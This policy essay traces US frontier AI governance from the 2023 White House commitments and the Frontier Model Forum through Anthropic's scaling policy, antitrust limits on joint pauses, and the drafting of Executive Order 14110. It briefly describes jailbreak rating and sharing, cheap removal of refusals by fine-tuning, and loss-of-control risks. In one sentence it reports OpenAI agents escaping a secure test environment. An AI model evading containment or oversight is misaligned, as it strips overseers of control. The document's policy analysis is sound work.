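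Meta became more cautious about open weights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This is close to what Bengio had told the Senate two years earlier, except that Zuckerberg still expected Meta to decide what to release.

Anthropic continued to ask for legislation but changed what it wanted the law to do. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, saying it preferred a federal standard but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. By 2026 it thought disclosure laws were no longer enough. Yet its leaked draft bill put the burden of proof on the Commerce Department, whereas in 2023 Amodei had wanted models to pass tests before release.

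Trump's June 2026 order created no new agency, and its voluntary tests are close to the partnership that OpenAI proposed in 2025. That September, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the "Department of AI" that Google had argued against in 2023. The bill also included a pause on advanced AI, which none of the six companies had asked for in 2023.

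## Self-governance by industry: the July 2023 commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies could start regulating themselves before Congress acted. In the usual plan for self-governance, the leading developers agree on safety practices, publish what they do, and check one another's work or pay outsiders to check it. Officials can later turn the practices that work into law. Companies know their own models best, and they can change a practice in weeks, while a statute may take years. But a company can ignore the plan, and the most careless developers have the least reason to join.

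In the July white paper, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought government would have to help create standards and make sure companies followed them. Competition is one reason, because a company that spends six more months on testing pays for the delay and may see a rival release its model first, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

### Eight promises to the White House

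On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what they promised:

1. to have their own staff and outside experts red-team models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security;
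2. to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
7. to prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
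8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitment on testing was the most specific. It covered biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves. But no test result would prevent a release, so a company could find a serious danger, describe it in a report and still sell the model without breaking the commitment.

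Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Models already in use were therefore exempt. A company that matched GPT-4 a year later could also have argued that its model was no more powerful and needed no tests. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. IBM, one of the eight, therefore had to test its next leading model even if it was far behind GPT-4.

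The promise on security covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign it three days after publishing the weights of Llama 2.

The document named no inspector and set no deadlines or penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers and might have treated a broken promise as deception, but it would have had trouble proving that a company had failed to "prioritize" research. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said the promises gave "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

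The White House agreed that new laws and enforcement would be necessary. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments.

### The Frontier Model Forum

As part of the July 2023 promise to share information, each company agreed to set up or join a body for developing common safety standards. Five days after making that promise, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum.

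Their joint announcement, published by Anthropic (2023), defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and are more capable than even the best existing ones. Unlike the white paper's definition, this one did not mention danger. It was also impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because a member had to have deployed a model better than any in existence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum now uses a more practical test, which counts any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company applying in December 2026 would have to beat the models that were widely available in December 2025, so it could be most of a year behind the leaders.

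Members also had to show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects. The Forum originally aimed to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The last aim is no longer among its core mandates.

The founders promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum was still planning one that would include academics and civil society, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The current version describes only an executive director and an operating board of members' representatives. The six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) all work for member companies. Employees of member companies therefore judge whether competitors that apply have good safety records,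 and whether the companies of their fellow board members still do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, and a $10 million AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024. In June 2026, Meserole told a House subcommittee that the Forum still had six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any Chinese developer is a member.

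In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, published on the day of the launch, Confino (2023) called the Forum perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum's tax status as a trade association allows it to lobby, but its own policy forbids it. It does answer official requests for comment, and its members lobby separately.

### What the Forum has produced

The Forum has a small budget, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The safety fund, which also has money from four philanthropic donors, has grown to $12 million, about an eighth of the white paper's estimate of the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

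The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, some with original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test, so it is a real contribution to testing outside the companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is run by AI companies, took over managing the fund's grants for research on the dangers of AI.

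By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. They cover subjects such as measuring training compute, securing AI agents and using outside assessors. A brief from May 2025 described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead to further tests or stronger safeguards. Another suggested publishing some biological test results, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private.

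The Frontier Model Forum's newest product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A sentence that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack software would rate much higher than a trick that takes an expert a week and produces little of practical use. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

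In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. For example, if one company finds a phrase that makes both its own model and a competitor's write malware, it can warn the competitor confidentially, and both can fix the problem before criminals discover it.

Outsiders cannot tell how often members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about jailbreaks and other security problems. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have successfully shared jailbreaks and safety protocols and that the information has helped them improve security. It does not give the number of warnings or describe a specific case. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they do not apply to the number of warnings or the average time a company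 takes to act on one. Outsiders can read the Forum's publications and see who received its grants, but they cannot verify its information-sharing, which is the part of its work that most directly concerns current dangers.

The agreement also does not replace the duty to report incidents to the government. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the two in a brief, describing incident reports as typically going one way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong.

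### How well the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by then. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to find flaws, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

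The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with four.

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of these six, the Forum's members | 74.4% |
| Average of the other ten | 40.7% |

The gap between members and non-members is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' behaviour, because the Forum admits only large developers that can document a record on safety. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. Companies got a point on one question for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and most of those that got it did so through their Forum membership.

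Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored anything and none got more than 66.7%, so the average cannot be above

(5 × 66.7%) ÷ 16 ≈ 20.8%.

Even the correct figure is weak evidence of how secure the weights are, because the companies promised to protect them, not to publish how, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The average watermarking score of 92.2%, by contrast, is inflated by companies that got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result on any promise.

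The results on testing and disclosure to officials are more worrying. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the dangers on the White House's list, and only those two had shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. These actions are less sensitive than security arrangements, so a company that had taken them would have had less reason to hide them.

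Wang and colleagues could not measure what the companies would have done without the promises. Microsoft, for example, had employed an AI red team since 2018 and had set up its joint review board with OpenAI in 2021, so its testing is not evidence that the White House changed Microsoft's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the seven original companies about their progress after one year and received six replies. It too found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what would count as evidence that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

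### Anthropic's conditions on itself

Some companies wrote much more specific rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes in laboratories. Anthropic put its models at level 2, for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much practical help to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act autonomously.

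Anthropic promised to test for level 3 abilities each time a model's effective compute quadrupled, and at least every three months. For instance, if training went from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 effective operations, the company would test at 4 × 10^25 and again at the end. If a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle, Anthropic would hold back its release and, if necessary, pause training.

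Anthropic's policy went further than the White House commitments because the company decided in advance what would make it stop. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could change the policy.

Other developers adopted similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. The policies had some effect. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter protections that its policy set for level 3.

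The promises to stop were less durable. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that a unilateral pause would not help if less careful developers continued, and promised regular public risk reports instead.

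Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. A limit that a company can remove once it becomes expensive gives the public little protection, as Anderljung and colleagues had feared. The obvious remedy is for the leading companies to agree to stop together, but that may be illegal.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, so three airlines that agreed to cancel flights could not defend themselves by arguing that the skies are too crowded.

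Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that a joint pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even if a court weighed the benefits, safety might not count as one. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that guessed wrong could have to pay triple damages.

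The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models:

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company, under public pressure | Low |
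| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each company | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | The companies, which have promised one another to stop | High |

Suppose three companies each hire the same auditor, who finds that the first company's model can help someone make a pathogen and tells all three to stop. The second company's model has passed its own tests, but its customers still lose an upgrade because of a competitor's failure. This is why Felstead considers the arrangement easier to defend than a formal agreement but not safe. The notices, inspections and penalties that would let the companies trust one another would also help a plaintiff prove that they had made an agreement.

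On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing development that called for companies to cooperate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI would match a commitment on evaluators that Anthropic had made (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

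*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explained that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The complaint also cites the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a head of safety at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune. These statements show that the companies wanted the same thing, but they are weaker evidence of an agreement, because each executive could have favoured slowing down without promising the others anything.

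The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. OpenAI did something like this later that month, when it paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. The plaintiffs object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had argued in the essay that the government would not have to take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. He was probably right about some kinds of cooperation, since the Forum's members had been exchanging jailbreaks for more than a year under rules meant to comply with antitrust law. Meserole asked Congress only for clearer guidance on what security information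 companies may share. The need for legal protection is much greater for a joint promise to stop training.

Politicians received the request poorly. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

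The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several people have asked them to protect work on AI safety. But the form of any waiver would matter, because a promise by federal officials not to sue would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Companies that stopped to comply with such a law would not be conspiring and would not need to trust one another's promises.

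## How the proposals reached the executive order

When President Biden's staff wrote Executive Order 14110, they could draw on the companies' July promises, the white paper, months of meetings and testimony to Congress. The White House did not publish its drafts or name the outsiders who helped, so anyone tracing an idea has to work from the finished text, a few officials' accounts and press reports.

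### What the wording shows

The order's reporting duties covered "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as large, broadly trained models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks. All three resemble examples that Anderljung and colleagues had published in July:

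| Danger | White paper | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" that could cause catastrophic harm | "powerful offensive cyber operations" using automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
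| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals | Not among the examples |

The wording on loss of control is the best evidence of a connection. Many people warned about weapons and hacking in 2023, but few would have chosen the phrase "through means of deception". Both texts also list the three shared examples in the same order, and a footnote in the white paper mentions automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Two groups are very unlikely to have written all this independently.

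The match does not show how the wording got into the order. A White House lawyer may have copied it from the white paper, one of the paper's 24 authors may have sent it to the White House, or both texts may follow an earlier document.

Other parts of the definition have older sources, so the drafters evidently assembled it from several existing texts. The order and the white paper both describe foundation models much as Stanford researchers did in 2021, and the white paper quotes the Stanford definition in a footnote. The order's list of what a model might endanger, "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", comes from the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which the order cites elsewhere.

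The shared figure of 10^26 operations is weaker evidence for the white paper's influence, because Matheny had given the same figure to a House committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 22 June, two weeks before the white paper came out.

The order also covered models that someone could easily modify. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whom Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback, explained why in an annotated copy of the order (CNAS, 2023). Companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove the refusals.

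Trump's June 2026 order deals with only one of the three dangers, hacking, although the Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's order.

### RAND's recommendations and drafts

RAND's part in the executive order is better documented than any other outside organisation's. It has advised the government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres.

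Matheny's proposals became much more specific during 2023. In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested that officials consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. By June, Matheny wanted a law requiring companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10^26 operations for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models.

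Section 4.2 of the order required reports on the same three subjects, but the drafters set the threshold for clusters at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, a hundred times as many as RAND's Matheny had suggested.

On 19 September Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six more recommendations. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, also listed earlier posts at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. A year later Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six", in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The two texts support a more modest claim:

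| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report large clusters, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on clusters; called for identity checks on foreign customers only |
| Make developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Made developers report how they protected their models |
| Have someone independent assess these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of their own tests |
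| Give companies a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and devices check their customers | Called for a screening framework, which would bind researchers with federal funding |
| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Left the details to the same framework |

The order addressed most of these subjects but usually replaced a proposed requirement with a report or a condition on research funding. It left out the most demanding recommendation, that an independent reviewer assess models much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.

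In December 2023, Politico investigated RAND's role. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed, that RAND helped with the drafting. This seems to refer to an internal RAND meeting that October. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny as saying only that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which could be true even if RAND drafted none of the order.

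RAND's own statements are good evidence that it contributed to the order. How much of section 4 RAND wrote is uncertain, because only one news organisation has reported that it wrote substantial drafts, and outsiders cannot compare those drafts with the final text.

### What White House staff said

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI from June 2023, traced the order mainly to the companies' voluntary commitments. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he recalled that Biden and Vice President Harris brought chief executives to the White House in May 2023 to discuss the commitments. He said the staff then worked out the details with the companies and "built on that" in the order.

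Until NIST finished its guidelines, the executive order required developers to report tests that covered nearly the same dangers as the July commitments. The companies' policy teams had negotiated those commitments themselves, so they had a documented influence on the order. Biden's main addition was a requirement that the companies give their test results to the government.

Buchanan also credited civil society with the idea of publishing a report on each new model, another of the July promises. The interviewer did not ask about RAND, so it means little that he did not mention it. Buchanan was inexact in recalling that the order made companies hand over test results before releasing their systems. Section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention release dates.

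Other officials emphasised the president's own interest. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and learning about voice cloning. According to the AP's story in Fortune (2023), the possibility of such fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. Biden's science advisers and Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and on the Thursday before the signing, a review of the order scheduled for 30 minutes lasted 70.

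Reed led the work on both the commitments and the order, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, the announcement of his hiring by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Elizabeth Kelly, whom Buchanan called "a key partner" in the order, later ran the AI Safety Institute. Aides told ABC News that former President Barack Obama had also helped draft the policy (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*).

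Aides' accounts make it hard to believe that any one outside group controlled the drafting, though aides have an obvious reason to describe their president as closely involved. On labelling, they give a specific reason for Biden's decision that did not depend on a think tank.

### Money and movements between institutions

Politico also reported on Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of them consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

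Matheny's career connects several of the institutions. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led White House policy on technology and national security, and took over RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Federal documents obtained by the newspaper show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan was the White House's chief AI adviser when RAND, under Matheny, offered its advice in 2023.

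RAND received money from the same foundation. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy in October 2023, to be spent as Matheny saw fit. In his letter, Cruz put the year's total at $16 million. The October gift came too late to have paid for much work on the executive order, which Biden signed that month. Matheny divided the money among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Cruz also objected that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

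The white paper came from an overlapping group of people. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, belonged to both the Centre for the Governance of AI and CNAS. The people thanked for feedback include Helen Toner of CSET, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and later recommended the gift to RAND. In a group this small, a phrase or a number could easily pass from one document to another without anyone planning it.

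There is much less evidence about the other think tanks than about RAND. CSET had supplied a senior official. The evidence for the Centre for the Governance of AI is mainly shared wording. For CNAS, it is shared authors and its staff's praise for the order, whose reporting duties CNAS (2023) called "one of the most consequential moves". None of this shows that the Centre or CNAS wrote any of the order.

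Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and that he answered only to Biden and senior White House officials. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so neither it nor its donors bore the cost. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

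### The congressional fellows

An earlier Politico investigation, in October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

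The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working temporarily in government. But it allowed a foundation with firm opinions about AI to support staff in offices that were writing AI policy. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows, received its first funding from Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described its purpose as supplying public servants who understand new technology, usually for one or two years. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves hosts to direct fellows' work entirely. By November 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats,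 and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's reply answers the charge that it gives fellows orders, but does less to address the subtler concern that a funder can influence policy by choosing which kinds of expertise to pay for. A senator with a free expert on biological weapons and none on tenant screening will probably hear more about biological weapons.

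Open Philanthropy's staff thought this sort of work could be effective. Muehlhauser, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included chip export controls and the international network of AI safety institutes, but not Biden's order. The post shows what the foundation's staff hoped to achieve but is only weak evidence that they achieved it.

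### Whether present harms lost out

The critics Politico interviewed feared that attention to long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules" that might restrain technology companies. Timnit Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had made a similar complaint about the pause letter.

Biden's order seems to have been written with present harms in mind. Safety and security is only one of its eight guiding principles. Others call for workers to have a say through collective bargaining, and for the government to enforce civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Later sections turned these principles into tasks. For example, the Attorney General had to report on AI in the criminal justice system, the Labor Department had to write principles for employers, and the White House budget office had to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers.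 Buchanan pointed to a long section on discrimination by health-care algorithms, for which the health department had produced guidance on schedule.

Civil rights groups also had access to the administration. The AP reported that labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, put significant pressure on the White House. At a meeting with civil society advocates in San Francisco that June, Biden told them to take as long as they needed. According to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the hardest questions inside the government was what to do about AI in law enforcement, including at the border. That question did not depend on concerns about superintelligence.

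The critics have a stronger case about legal force. The order's new requirements for AI companies concerned powerful models and large computing clusters, while much of its work on present harms consisted of guidance, studies and principles. An administration official also told reporters that the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines.

This difference may reflect existing law as well as priorities, since the order was strictest where the law had the largest gap. Agencies could already sue a lender or landlord for discrimination, whether or not an algorithm was involved, but they had no regular way to learn that a company was training a model that might help someone make a weapon.

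### Proposals that failed despite powerful sponsors

Access to officials was not enough to get a proposal into the executive order. Altman and Microsoft had more access to the White House than almost anyone, and both asked for licences and a new agency, but the order included neither. The fellowships were most visible in Congress, which did less than any other branch of government. Blumenthal had a fellow from OpenAI and a licensing framework with a Republican partner, and Schumer's three partners also had fellows, but Congress passed no law on frontier models.

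Politico reported that RAND worked on the section of the order where Alstott's recommendations would have belonged. Even so, the strictest of them, on independent assessments and holding back unsafe models, did not get into the order.

Limited legal authority explains much of this. Buchanan said the administration was using its powers "to the fullest" but could not require companies to make AI systems more secure, mark AI-generated content or tell the public what data they had trained on.

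The order left out some proposals that Biden could have adopted. In June Matheny had suggested that federal contracts require cloud providers to check every customer who wanted to train a large model. A president has wide power over the terms of government purchases, and Matheny led the organisation that was advising on the order. The drafters instead called for regulations on foreign customers. They also passed over Microsoft's plan to use the same purchasing power to make certain suppliers attest that they followed NIST's framework.
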